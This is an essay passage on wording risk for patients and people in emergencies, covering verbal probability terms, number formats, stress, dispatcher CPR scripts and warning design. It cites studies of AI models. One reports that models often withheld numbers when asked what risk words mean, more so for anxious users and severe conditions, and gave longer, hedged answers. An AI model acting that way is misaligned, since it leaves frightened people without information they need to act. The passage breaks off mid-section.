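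Overestimating a hazard risk makes people more cautious, which is often the safer mistake, but overestimating an action risk can put them off the act that would save them. In the chest pain example, a needless trip counted as 1 unit of harm and a prompt trip for a real heart attack as a gain of 200, so the threshold was about 0.5%. If the recommended step also included a drug that seriously injures 1 in 2,000 people, whether or not they are having a heart attack, and each injury counted as 50 units, the drug's expected harm would be 50/2,000 = 0.025 units. That would raise the harm of a needless trip to 1.025 units and lower the gain from a prompt trip for a real heart attack to 199.975. The threshold would become 1.025/201, which is still about 0.5%.

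A patient who reads that the injury is "rare" and takes that to mean 18% would expect 0.18 × 50 = 9 units of harm from the drug, which gives a threshold of 10/201, or 5%. A patient who reads the number and remembers it as 2.1% would expect 1.05 units, which gives a threshold of 2.05/201, or 1%. If the risk of a heart attack is 2%, only the patient who read the number would accept the treatment. Real patients don't do this arithmetic, and the weights are invented, but a true and apparently reassuring word could put someone off a treatment they need.

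The ten trials come from two British research teams and cover only drug side effects. Nine gave an imaginary situation to members of the public or visitors to a cancer website. In all ten, participants answered soon after reading. None of the trials tested how people understand the chance that a symptom is dangerous. The participants were also calm, so frightened people may respond differently.

Doctors often avoid numbers because they expect patients to dislike or misunderstand them. In one survey that Andreadis and colleagues cite, only about 35% of obstetricians and gynecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. But most patients seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences researchers had measured, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words.

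Adding a word to a number can distort how people interpret the number. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which words and numbers together led to higher estimates than numbers alone for every side effect of a cancer drug that the researchers asked about. Four of these differences were statistically significant. There is therefore little reason to add "rare" when an assistant can give the number.

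### Denominators and the "1 in X" effect

People can also misjudge risks given as numbers. One reason is denominator neglect, the tendency to focus on the numerator (the 5 in "5 in 1,000") and pay too little attention to the denominator (the 1,000). Someone who does this may find 90 deaths in 10,000 more alarming than 2 deaths in 100, although 2 in 100 is more than twice the risk.

Denominator neglect is well known, but the evidence for it in health messages is mixed. The Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed 316 articles, published up to 2020, on how to communicate health probabilities. One of its reports, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), covers how large a single risk seems and how people respond to it. A classic pair of experiments found that larger numerators affected people's feelings about a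 risk more than changes in the denominator did. But only one of five other comparisons that varied numerators and denominators found a difference in how likely the event seemed. The reviewers concluded that the effect of changing denominators was unclear.

The evidence for the "1 in X" effect was much stronger. People tend to think a risk is larger, or worry about it more, when it appears as 1 in X than when it appears as a percentage or a number out of 100 or 1,000. For example, 1 in 200 tends to feel larger than 5 in 1,000 or 0.5%. Sixteen of 22 findings showed the effect, at least under some conditions. Simple denominator neglect can't explain it, because someone who looked only at numerators would think 5 in 1,000 was worse than 1 in 200. One possible explanation is that "1 in 200" makes readers imagine one particular person, who might be themselves.

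By contrast, percentages and fixed denominators seem to give people the same impression of a risk, as five comparisons of the two formats found no difference in how likely people thought the event was. Even specialists can make mistakes when converting between formats. The review's table of practical examples twice treats 1% as equal to 10 in 100.

The 1 in X format can also confuse people who have to compare two risks, because a bigger X means a smaller risk. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, review how well people find, remember, compare and calculate with probabilities. In two of four experiments, people were better at picking the larger risk when both had the same denominator than when both appeared as 1 in X. There was no difference in the other two. The evidence on arithmetic is stronger, since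 all four of the more credible findings showed that people calculate more accurately when the denominators match. Most of the other evidence in the review was weak or insufficient.

In an emergency, people have to compare the danger they fear with the danger of the treatment, and they shouldn't need arithmetic to do it. Stating both risks out of the same number lets them compare the two at a glance. For example, with invented figures, an assistant could write: "Of 1,000 people with pain like this, about 20 are having a heart attack. Of 1,000 people who take this drug, about 1 has serious bleeding." If it wrote "1 in 50" and "1 in 1,000" instead, a hurried reader might notice only that 1,000 is the larger number.

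Assistants should also avoid needless decimals. In one large experiment, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall worsened with each extra decimal place. They also trusted percentages less if they had two or more decimal places. "About 2%" is better than "2.14%", which also suggests more precision than almost any estimate of an individual's risk has.

### One risk written five ways

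Suppose a drug causes a severe allergic reaction in 1 of every 1,000 people who take it. An assistant could describe this risk in at least five ways.

| Wording | Likely effect on a reader |
|---|---|
| "An uncommon side effect" | Correct by the European definition, but readers put "uncommon" at about 18% on average, and single answers run from 0% to 90%. |
| "A 0.1% chance" | Gives a much lower and more accurate impression than the word, though people who struggle with decimals may misread it. |
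| "A 1 in 1,000 chance" | Easy to say aloud, but may feel larger than 0.1% and is harder to compare with a risk such as 1 in 250. |
| "10 in 10,000 people" | Probably feels about as large as 0.1% and is easy to compare with other risks out of 10,000, though some readers may notice only the 10. |
| "Uncommon (1 in 1,000)" | Meets most people's wish for a number, but the word may push their estimate above what the number alone would produce. |

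The third wording is a borderline case of the "1 in X" effect, because 1,000 is also a standard fixed denominator. The effect should be clearer when comparing "1 in 250" with "4 in 1,000". None of the five wordings is false. "Rare" would be wrong by the European definition, because a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000 falls just inside "uncommon".

For an action risk like this one, an assistant that knows the figure should usually give it as a number of people out of 1,000 or 10,000 and use the same denominator for the danger the drug treats. A percentage would work nearly as well for a 2% risk, but percentages below 1% are awkward. The "1 in X" format may be useful for a hazard risk that people tend to dismiss. But choosing a format because it makes the risk feel larger is a form of persuasion, and Ancker and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount of worry to judge it against.

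### From perceptions to behavior

Changing how large a risk seems is easier than showing that people then act differently. The second Making Numbers Meaningful report includes 282 findings about perceptions or feelings and only 67 about behavior or intentions, most of them self-reported. In their summary, Ancker and colleagues list only three techniques with moderate or strong evidence that they affect behavior or intentions: the 1 in X format, stories about individual people, and framing (choosing among true wordings of the same facts that lead people to different decisions).

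They also report strong evidence that words affect people's intentions more than numbers do. Eight of ten findings supported this, mostly from studies that asked whether people would take a drug after reading about its side effects. Büchter and colleagues measured willingness to take a drug on a six-point scale. Numbers made people more willing than words did, by 1.45 points for very common side effects, 0.90 for common ones and 0.39 for rare ones. The difference was smallest for rare side effects, which are closest to the small risks that matter in emergencies.

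Researchers know almost nothing about what happens to people after they leave the experiment. None of the 27 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed showed directly that better leaflets reduced medication errors, hospital admissions or deaths.

A British health scare in 1995 suggests that wording can affect behavior on a large scale. As Büchter and colleagues recount, news reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was 0.014%, or about 1 woman in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. But this was not an experiment, and an official warning might have alarmed people however the risk was expressed.

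### How AI models interpret the same words

An assistant may have to explain words for probability as well as use them. For example, someone about to give a child a medicine may ask what "rare" means on the leaflet. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions of this kind in March 2025. They sent each model 800 prompts covering ten terms, and varied how severe the medical condition was and whether the person sounded anxious.

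In their first experiment, the researchers wrote the questions as an ordinary patient might and counted how often the models gave no number. GPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini in 93.0%, Grok in 76.1% and Claude in 30.9%. Giving no number can be honest when nobody knows the risk, but these questions were about what a word means, and for several of the terms the models could have given the official European range.

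The models were even less likely to give a number to the people who might need one most. The odds of withholding it were 4.63 times as high when the question sounded anxious and 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe. GPT-4o and Gemini hardly ever gave numbers, so the change was easiest to see in Grok and Claude. If half of the prompts were anxious, as the published margins of error imply, Grok withheld a number for about 61% of calm prompts and 91% of anxious ones, and Claude for about 19% and 43%.

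Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer, and a severe condition made them 15% longer. The language became slightly easier to read, by 3.7 points for anxious questions on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Jackson and colleagues note that others have seen longer and more readable answers as a strength of language models. That may be true for someone with a week to think about a diagnosis, but in an emergency the extra length can cause problems. An answer that grows from 200 to 338 words takes about 35 seconds longer to read at a normal pace, and a frightened reader may miss the instruction in the extra text.

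In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to answer with a single probability. The table compares the models' answers to calm questions about mild conditions with the averages that Andreadis and colleagues found for people.

| Term | European leaflets | People's average | Four models' average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% |
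| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% |
| Unlikely | – | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0–20.5% |
| Possible | – | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8–55.5% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8–80.0% |
| Probable | – | 69.9% | 69.5% | 63.0–75.0% |
| Likely | – | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8–74.2% |
| Usual | – | 75.4% | 42.0% | 15.1–52.5% |
| Very likely | – | 84.3% | 82.2% | 77.0–90.0% |

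Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to ordinary people than to the official definitions. That is true of some terms, but for "rare" it depends on whether one compares ratios or percentage points. The models' average of 4.2% is 42 times the top of the official range and less than half of the human average, so it is much closer to the human average as a ratio but slightly closer to the official range in percentage points. For "common", Grok (24.5%) and Claude (16.5%) were closer to the official range than to the human average.

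In the table, the models' average was within three percentage points of the human average for "unlikely", "probable", "likely" and "very likely", which express chance. The gap was larger for most of the words that express frequency, such as "rare", "common" and "usual". Estimates for "possible" differed particularly widely, with Grok putting it at 13.8% and Gemini at 55.5%, so a reader can learn almost nothing about the size of the risk from a sentence like "a heart attack is possible".

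Whether a model should interpret risk words as ordinary people do depends on its task. When it writes for the public, it helps to account for the many readers who will take "rare" to mean 10%. When it explains a leaflet, it should give the official meaning. If it tells a parent that a "rare" reaction affects about 4% of patients, that figure is at least 40 times too high, and the parent may decide not to give the medicine.

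Anxious wording or a more severe condition also significantly changed the number given for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term. The official definitions are fixed, so a model explaining a leaflet correctly would have given the same range every time.

### Evidence from other models

All four of these models are old, and their successors may behave differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) is newer and broader. It compares 19 models' answers for 11 terms with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. When asked for an explanation as well as a number, each model varied less in its answers, but the models differed more from one another. People who consult two assistants may therefore get two confident explanations that disagree.

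The same study tests whether a model's translation from words to numbers agrees with its translation from numbers to words. Most models were reasonably coherent, but a few did no better than chance. A model that fails this test could read "unlikely" in a medical source, convert it to a percentage, and later describe that percentage with a word that means something else.

Intelligence agencies have long tried to standardize "words of estimative probability", such as "probable", "we doubt" and "little chance". A study of these phrases in *npj Complexity* (2026) used older AI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the preprint, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) report that the GPT models matched human estimates for some phrases but not others. The models differed significantly from people on 13 of 17 phrases, according to Ballon's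 *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an account from the researchers' own institute. People took "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four-fifths. The gap was small for extreme phrases such as "almost certain" and "almost no chance".

The four models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave "likely" a slightly lower probability than people did, on average. The two studies used different models, sentences and human benchmarks, so GPT-4's overestimate of the word may not apply to language models in general. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-3.5's estimates were closer to people's than GPT-4's in several cases. Replacing "they" with "he" or "she" also made the models' estimates less varied, although the pronoun doesn't change what "likely" means.

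Judging models against an average human answer can make people look more consistent than they are. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) compared ten models with the most common human answer for each expression, and seven matched it better than individual people did on average. Even an assistant that used every word as the typical person does would often be talking to someone who understands it differently, so better models alone can't solve the problem. Mayank Kejriwal, one of the *npj Complexity* researchers, told Ballon that a system should ask what the user means by a vague term or at least show how it is interpreting it. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, but an assistant can add a number such as "about 2 in 100" in a second.

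### Choosing a word for a known risk

An assistant sometimes has to do the reverse and turn a number into a word. A hospital might use a prediction program to calculate a patient's risk and a language model to explain it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this task. Most were small open models, and the strongest was OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

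The researchers simulated a prediction program's output. They chose ten likelihoods, from 5% to 95%, and ten levels of certainty. For each of the 100 combinations, they drew 100 numbers scattered around the likelihood and put them in a prompt about a flood, cancer, a severe allergic reaction to a painkiller, or one of three less serious subjects. The model had to choose one of seven terms, which run from least to most likely as follows:

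exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely, unlikely, about as likely as not, likely, very likely, virtually certain

It also chose from a similar list, running from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", to describe how certain the prediction was. The researchers repeated each prompt ten times and gave each model two kinds of score, both from 0 to 1. The consistency score is the share of pairs of repeated answers that used the same word. The calibration score measures whether a model used stronger words for higher numbers. To calculate it, the researchers compared pairs of cases that the model had described with different words. A pair earned 1 point if the case with the stronger word had the higher likelihood, half a point if the likelihoods were equal, and nothing if it had the lower likelihood. They divided the total by the maximum possible and subtracted a penalty if the model never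 used some of the words.

GPT-5.4 chose the same word every time, for a consistency score of 1.0, and scored 0.96 for calibration on likelihood. Most of the other models also scored above 0.8 for consistency, but their calibration was worse. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored 0.78 and 0.70 for calibration, and a small DeepSeek model scored 0.18. A model can therefore give the same wrong answer each time, so asking it the same question twice won't reveal the mistake.

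Every model did badly at describing certainty. None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, because the models kept choosing moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the data showed. The exact scores depend on how certainty is measured, and a different method raised GPT-5.4's to 0.57. Giving the models the correct likelihood and level of certainty, instead of the 100 numbers, did not improve either kind of calibration. The models no longer had to calculate anything, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words.

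The calibration score measures only whether a model uses stronger words for higher risks. A model could call a 5% risk "likely" and still score well if it used stronger words for anything above 5%. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the models' choices with ranges that experts had set for the terms. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, and most of the other models' by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate likelihood. An 8-point error does little harm when someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it is four times the husband's risk of a heart attack in the chest pain example.

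The test also didn't include very small risks, as the lowest likelihood in it was 5%. GPT-5.4 used all seven terms, so it must have described at least one risk of 5% or more as "exceptionally unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves that term for probabilities of 1% or less. The scoring encouraged this mistake by penalizing models that left a term unused, even though no risk in the test was small enough to be called "exceptionally unlikely".

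In the chest pain example, a 5% chance of a heart attack is ten times the threshold for going to hospital, but someone who read that it was "exceptionally unlikely" would probably go to bed. The seven terms also do little to help an assistant distinguish a 2% risk, which justifies the trip, from a 0.1% risk, which does not. For risks this small, an assistant that has a good number should give it.

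## How to word and order instructions under time pressure

Participants in the experiments on "rare" and "1 in 1,000" were calm, and misreading a leaflet would not have harmed them. The woman asking about her husband's tight chest is frightened, and he is telling her not to fuss. She may read the assistant's answer once, quickly, while watching him. Even if the answer is accurate, she may miss an instruction near the end or not act on one that sounds optional.

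### What stress and hurry do to a listener

People rely on working memory to follow instructions. It holds a small amount of information while they use it. Someone told to kneel beside a patient, put both hands on the center of the chest and keep their arms straight has to remember the last step while doing the first. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Dang, 2017) summarizes a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, on how acute stress affects such abilities. Stress weakened working memory. It also made people worse at switching between ways of thinking and ignoring irrelevant information, but better at holding back an automatic response.

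Dang doubts the last two findings, arguing that the team put several tasks in the wrong category. Shields, who led the meta-analysis, defended the categories in *Response* (2017). They disagree about attention and self-control, but Dang does not dispute that stress weakens working memory.

Even trained people have trouble when they must remember more. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked 42 pilots, half of them after a stressful task, to compare each item on a screen with an earlier one. The pilots answered more slowly and less accurately when they had more to keep in mind.

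Callers in real emergencies can be far more distressed than volunteers in a laboratory. In *All sorts of colours of emotions*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 ambulance call handlers in the United Kingdom, and nearly all named strong emotion as a barrier to CPR. One call handler was counting compressions aloud when she realized that the caller might not even be holding the phone, because all she could hear was screaming. Another described callers who could not manage a standard breathing check, in which they say "now" each time the patient breathes in, and said she had sometimes had to start it five times. People who can type a question to an AI assistant are probably less overwhelmed, but they may become more so if the patient gets worse.

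Time pressure may also give wording more influence. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 26 students chose repeatedly between a gamble and a sure amount of money. A student who started with 60 yuan might see the sure option as "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan", both of which leave 15 yuan. With no time limit, students gambled 36% of the time when the sure option was worded as keeping money and 49% when it was worded as losing it. With one second to decide, those rates were 11% and 85%, so the gap grew from 13 percentage points to 74. Eye tracking showed that students under time pressure looked at the options about half as often as they did with no limit, and spent more of their time on the sure one.

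This result is striking but fragile. The researchers told students to consider carefully in one condition and to be quick in the other, so the deadline was not the only difference. In a second experiment, with 24 students, a deadline did not enlarge the framing effect overall, and the result depended on which option appeared first. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reviews studies of time pressure and reports that most found people more willing to gamble over gains, the opposite of what Gong and colleagues saw. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* found the same pattern as Gong and colleagues but reports that there is no consensus. All of this research concerns small sums of money, and someone with chest pain has more than a second to decide.

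*Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a second meta-analysis, on how stress affects decisions under uncertainty. The meta-analysis found a significant effect only in tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy. Going to bed with a tight chest resembles those tasks, since it brings immediate relief and a small chance of disaster. But the evidence on memory is firmer, and it is enough to justify keeping emergency instructions short.

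### Whether findings from calm readers carry over

Some of the research on words and numbers probably applies in emergencies. There is no reason to expect frightened people to read "rare" more accurately than calm people do, so they will probably still interpret it differently from its official meaning. It is less certain that numbers keep their advantage over words, because a number helps only people who have the time and attention to work out what it means for them.

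The closest test of this was a set of three wildfire experiments with 180 people. Participants learned the risk to a house from a text or one of five kinds of map, then decided whether to stay or leave. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* (Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2019) summarizes this earlier work and reports that people with enough time did about equally well with every format, while those under time pressure did best with maps that used a spectrum of colors. *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues) describes the same experiments a little differently. It reports that people who read numbers made the right decision more often than people who saw maps when there was no hurry, but did significantly worse under time pressure.

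On either account, results from unhurried readers did not reliably predict what worked under a deadline. But the experiments compared text with maps, so they can't show whether a hurried reader does better with "2 in 100" or with "unlikely". Nobody seems to have tested those two wordings on people who were both frightened and short of time.

Tornado research is more encouraging about numbers. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues gave 489 students forecasts for 40 imaginary storms, with seven updates for each storm. Students lost at least 303 points for going to a shelter and 1,500 if a tornado caught them outside one, so sheltering made sense at a risk of roughly 20% or more. Students who saw a percentage understood the risk better, made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than students who saw the usual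 "watch" and "warning" categories. Students trusted color-coded forecasts least, and often thought the colors showed how severe a tornado would be when they actually showed how likely it was. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* also found, in two experiments, that including probabilities helped people understand warnings.

These students had to keep track of changing information, which is part of what makes an emergency hard, but they had no reason to be afraid. Colors helped people under time pressure in the wildfire experiments and misled them in the tornado one, so there is no single best format for emergencies. *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* tracked the eyes of 81 people living near a volcano in New Zealand. A map that combined the hazards into zones from low to high danger could make people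 feel more threatened and decide more cautiously under pressure, while paying limited attention to the map.

People can also understand a small number without acting on it. *Message Delivery Strategy Influences Willingness to Comply With Biosecurity* reports a decision game about preventing infections in which players followed the precautions 58% of the time when they saw the risk as a number and 68% when they saw it as a phrase, though the difference could be due to chance. The size of the risk had a much larger effect, and players complied only 26% of the time when it was 1%. People can take a bare "1%" to mean that they don't need to act, although it is twice the threshold for going to hospital in the chest pain example.

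People who are slow to seek help may be the least able to use a numerical risk estimate. *Effect of Health Literacy on Decision Delay* studied 216 people who had had heart attacks. Of those who decided to get help within an hour of noticing symptoms, 48% had adequate health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information), compared with 15% of those who took longer. Education, money and age could explain part of this difference.

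An assistant should give a reliable figure for the risk if it has one, but put it after the instruction, so that people who read only the first sentence still know what to do. Those who read on can use the figure to check the reason for the instruction.

### How dispatchers get callers to start CPR

Emergency dispatchers have a lot of experience giving instructions to frightened people. One of their hardest tasks is persuading a caller to press on the chest of someone who may be dying. Fewer than 10% of people whose hearts stop outside a hospital survive with good brain function, and CPR from a bystander more than doubles that chance.

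*‘We're going to do CPR’* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) studied the words that dispatchers used to introduce CPR in 424 emergency calls. In every call, the caller was with the patient, the dispatcher recognized a cardiac arrest, and paramedics later confirmed it. When dispatchers asked whether callers wanted to do CPR, 43% agreed, compared with 84% when dispatchers said "we need to do CPR" and 97% when they said "we are going to do CPR".

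We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference the wording caused, because it wasn't assigned at random. Dispatchers may ask a gentle question when a caller sounds doubtful and say "we are going to do CPR" when a caller sounds ready. Reluctant callers would then be more likely to hear the weakest wording, so agreement would be lower with that wording even if it made no difference. Dispatchers might instead save their firmest wording for reluctant callers, which would make it look less effective than it is.

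Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of willing callers and 30% of reluctant ones agree, whatever the dispatcher says. For sorting alone to produce the observed rates, about 81% of the callers who heard "do you want to" would have to be reluctant, compared with only 1% or 2% of those who heard "we are going to". Dispatchers are unlikely to sort callers that accurately after a minute on the phone. The wording therefore probably explains some of the gap, but only a randomized trial could establish how much.

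Of the 66 callers who initially declined to perform CPR, 25 agreed after the dispatcher tried again. *Caller resistance to perform cardio-pulmonary resuscitation in emergency calls for cardiac arrest* looks at how call-takers responded to people who thought, for example, that it was too late. Explaining the purpose of CPR, as in "this is to help him in the meantime", seemed to persuade callers, while "it's up to you" did not. *Breaking down barriers* found that call-takers facing such doubts tended to combine encouragement and a firm instruction with a reason or some context, such as telling the caller that the ambulance was on its way.

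An AI assistant can be as firm as an emergency dispatcher, but perhaps shouldn't use the same words. A dispatcher can say "We are going to do CPR" because they will stay on the line, count aloud and send a crew. A text assistant can do none of this, so "we" suggests a partner who isn't there. "Start chest compressions now" is just as direct and doesn't imply a partner, though we can't tell from Riou and colleagues' figures how well it would work.

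CPR can be delayed even when the caller is willing to help. Missel and Dowker (2024), in *Barriers to the Initiation of Telecommunicator-CPR*, analyzed recordings of 65 cardiac arrest calls to one American dispatch center. Some delays occurred because callers were distressed, hesitant, or unwilling or unable to act. Others came from how the call went, including gaps in communication, nonessential questions, and slow or incomplete checks of whether the patient was awake and breathing normally. Getting the patient into position was another common cause of delay.

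The calls in which dispatchers missed the arrest altogether often involved agonal breathing, the slow gasps that can continue after the heart stops. Callers described it with words like "snoring" or "slow", and dispatchers did not recognize what these words meant or check whether the breathing was effective. An AI assistant will get the same descriptions. If a user writes that someone won't wake up and is "snoring strangely", the assistant should treat this as a possible cardiac arrest, not sleep.

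The call-handlers in Farquharson and colleagues' study described similar problems. Callers reported that a gasping patient was breathing, confused "breathing" with "bleeding", or feared doing harm, and many could not get a heavy person off a bed. Instructions on hand position are little use to a small woman whose husband is lying on a soft mattress, so an assistant should first tell her to get him flat on the floor.

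### Shorter scripts

If stress reduces what people can hold in mind, simpler instructions should help. *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Thailand with 42 university students who had never learned CPR. Each student made one simulated emergency call beside a manikin that recorded compressions. A randomly chosen half heard the national dispatcher script, which has 21 steps, and the other half heard a simplified script with 16. Each step in the simplified script gave a single action without unnecessary explanation, and the dispatcher added short encouragements such as "You can save this life—start now!"

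| Outcome | Standard script (21 students) | Simplified script (21 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to recognize the cardiac arrest | 74 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Median time to first compression | 260 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Median mental effort, from 1 (lowest) to 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Let the chest rise fully between compressions | 4 students | 9 students |
| Pressed at the recommended speed | 2 students | 1 student |
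| Pressed deep enough (at least 5 cm) | 0 students | 0 students |

The differences in recognition time and mental effort were statistically significant, but the 72-second difference in time to the first compression was not. It would matter a great deal if a larger trial confirmed it.

The simplified script also left out the step where the dispatcher verifies the address, so part of the time it saved may have come from asking less rather than from clearer wording. The omission was harmless with a manikin, but in a real call the crew would not know where to go if the line dropped. Someone shortening an AI assistant's answer could make the same mistake by cutting "call an ambulance" to get to compressions sooner.

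Neither script got anyone to press deep enough. *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment* (Caplliure-Llopis, Bonet and colleagues, 2025) found similar difficulties in six simulated calls from homes in Spain. The dispatchers did not know the calls were simulated. All six callers laid the patient on their back as instructed. Only two pressed to the right depth, though just three had heard how deep to press, and only two kept the right speed. Six calls are too few to establish a rate, but the two studies together suggest that words alone are a poor way to teach a physical skill in a few minutes. An assistant that can speak could count the rhythm aloud, and one with a camera might be able to correct the user's technique.

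When dispatchers in the Thai simulation paused, most of the students stopped pressing. A text assistant pauses after every answer, so its first answer should tell people to keep going until a professional takes over. Otherwise, they may stop to read the screen.

### What public warnings need to contain

Officials who write public warnings face a harder version of the same problem because they can't hear whether anyone has understood. In 1990 the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed decades of studies and identified five things a warning should cover: what the danger is, where it will strike, how long people have, what they should do, and who is issuing the warning. Mileti and Sorensen also advised officials to be specific and to speak with certainty even when the danger is uncertain. An official can do that honestly by being firm about the action, as in "Leave now.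 The fire may not reach you, but the road could close."

Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's protective action decision model explains why each of these items matters. People first have to notice a warning and understand it. They then ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they have to act now. When they can't answer one of these questions, they check elsewhere before acting, which is called milling.

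Milling, or checking with others before acting, is often a sensible response to an incomplete message, though it can look like denial. A family that hears a siren without knowing what it means has good reason to call a neighbor. A warning that answers the obvious questions should shorten the delay, but warnings alone often achieve little. Gulacsik and colleagues cite a study of the 2008–2010 tornado seasons in which people inside a warned area were no more likely to take shelter than people elsewhere in the same county.

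When American phone alerts began in 2012, they were limited to 90 characters, which left no room to answer people's questions. The standard tornado alert named the hazard, gave an end time, and told people to take shelter and then check local media. That last instruction encouraged milling, the search for more information before acting. In experiments with invented alerts, Michele Wood, Mileti and colleagues found that people understood and believed messages of up to 1,380 characters better than 90-character ones, so longer alerts should leave people with less to look up. The limit on most American phones is now 360 characters.

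These findings are compatible with the case for short dispatcher scripts because warnings and scripts do different jobs. People who receive a warning were thinking about something else, so they need enough detail to believe it. Someone who calls an emergency line already believes that something is wrong, and extra detail distracts them from the next action. Extra words are a problem when they don't answer a question that the person would otherwise stop to ask.

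The best order also depends on what the person already knows. The tornado alert began with the hazard because its readers may not have known anything was wrong. The woman with the sick husband has already noticed the danger and chosen whom to ask, so an assistant can start with the instruction. But if someone mentions in passing that the kitchen smells of rotten eggs, "go outside" alone would be confusing. "Leave the house now, because that could be a gas leak" gives both the action and the hazard.

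People may also use an AI assistant to mill, or seek confirmation of a warning before acting on it. Someone who asks whether a tsunami alert is real is using up time they could spend evacuating. The assistant should tell them to move to high ground first and check the official warning on the way, without lecturing them on tsunamis.

### Whether firm wording manipulates people

The case against firm wording starts from autonomy, a person's right to make their own decisions. A dispatcher who says "We are going to do CPR" doesn't ask whether the caller agrees. If this wording works because frightened people don't notice that they can refuse, the dispatcher has obtained compliance without consent. Four of the call-handlers in Farquharson and colleagues' study found children easier to instruct than adults, probably because children question less. It is reasonable to worry about a technique that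 works by making adults question less too.

Some people also have good reasons to refuse. The call-handlers described relatives and carers who were unsure whether a dying patient had asked not to be resuscitated. Gong and colleagues' first experiment suggests that wording has more influence on people in a hurry. If so, firm wording most affects the people least able to examine it. A company that trained its assistant to maximize compliance would have that influence over millions of people, including those the assistant advised badly.

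The usual reply is that no wording is neutral. "Do you want to do CPR?" sounds respectful, but it treats the patient's survival as a matter of the caller's preference. Matzen and colleagues' wildfire experiments show that presentation affects decisions. They paid 98 people small sums for deciding correctly whether to leave a cabin. If the cabin burned, leaving was worth 13 cents more than staying, and if it didn't burn, staying was worth 7 cents more than leaving. Leaving therefore paid more on average when the risk of fire was above 7/(13 + 7), or 35%. Participants saw each risk as a number or as rows of icons, and they left more often with icons. Only 4 of the 98 used the same threshold regardless of format.

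*Visualizing in the Mind's Eye* (2026) reports that more concrete pictures of wildfire risk, such as burning homes, changed what people imagined, which in turn affected their feelings and decisions, sometimes in unexpected ways. Designers also can't always predict whether a picture will make people more or less cautious than text would. Studies have found both effects, and *Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) set out to explain why.

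This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify every kind of influence. "He will die unless you call" would also influence the woman, but it would be false. Firm wording is easier to defend because it changes the phrasing of a request without changing the facts. The listener can still ask why, get a true answer and refuse. A caller who later learned why the dispatcher said "we are going to do CPR" would probably not feel cheated, but someone would feel cheated if they learned that an assistant had exaggerated a risk to get them moving. Giving reluctant callers a reason also seemed to work better than telling them it was up to them, so an adviser can respect callers' judgment and still persuade them.

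How firm an assistant should be depends on whose decision it is. An unconscious man can't choose, and his chance of survival matters more than a bystander's reluctance to help. The husband with the tight chest is awake and can refuse an ambulance, so the assistant can tell his wife to call but should not help her deceive him.

Whether an assistant should give a direct instruction also depends on whether a reasonable preference could change the answer. Hardly anyone's preferences would change the advice to call for help about a possible heart attack, so the assistant can fairly say "call now." But if a family is deciding whether to move a frail grandfather before a distant fire reaches them, both moving him and staying carry real dangers. The assistant should state both risks and let the family weigh them, unless there is too little time.

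### Rewriting a hedged answer

Jackson and colleagues found that anxious questions got longer answers. An invented answer to the woman's question shows how that length, together with a careful tone, can bury the advice:

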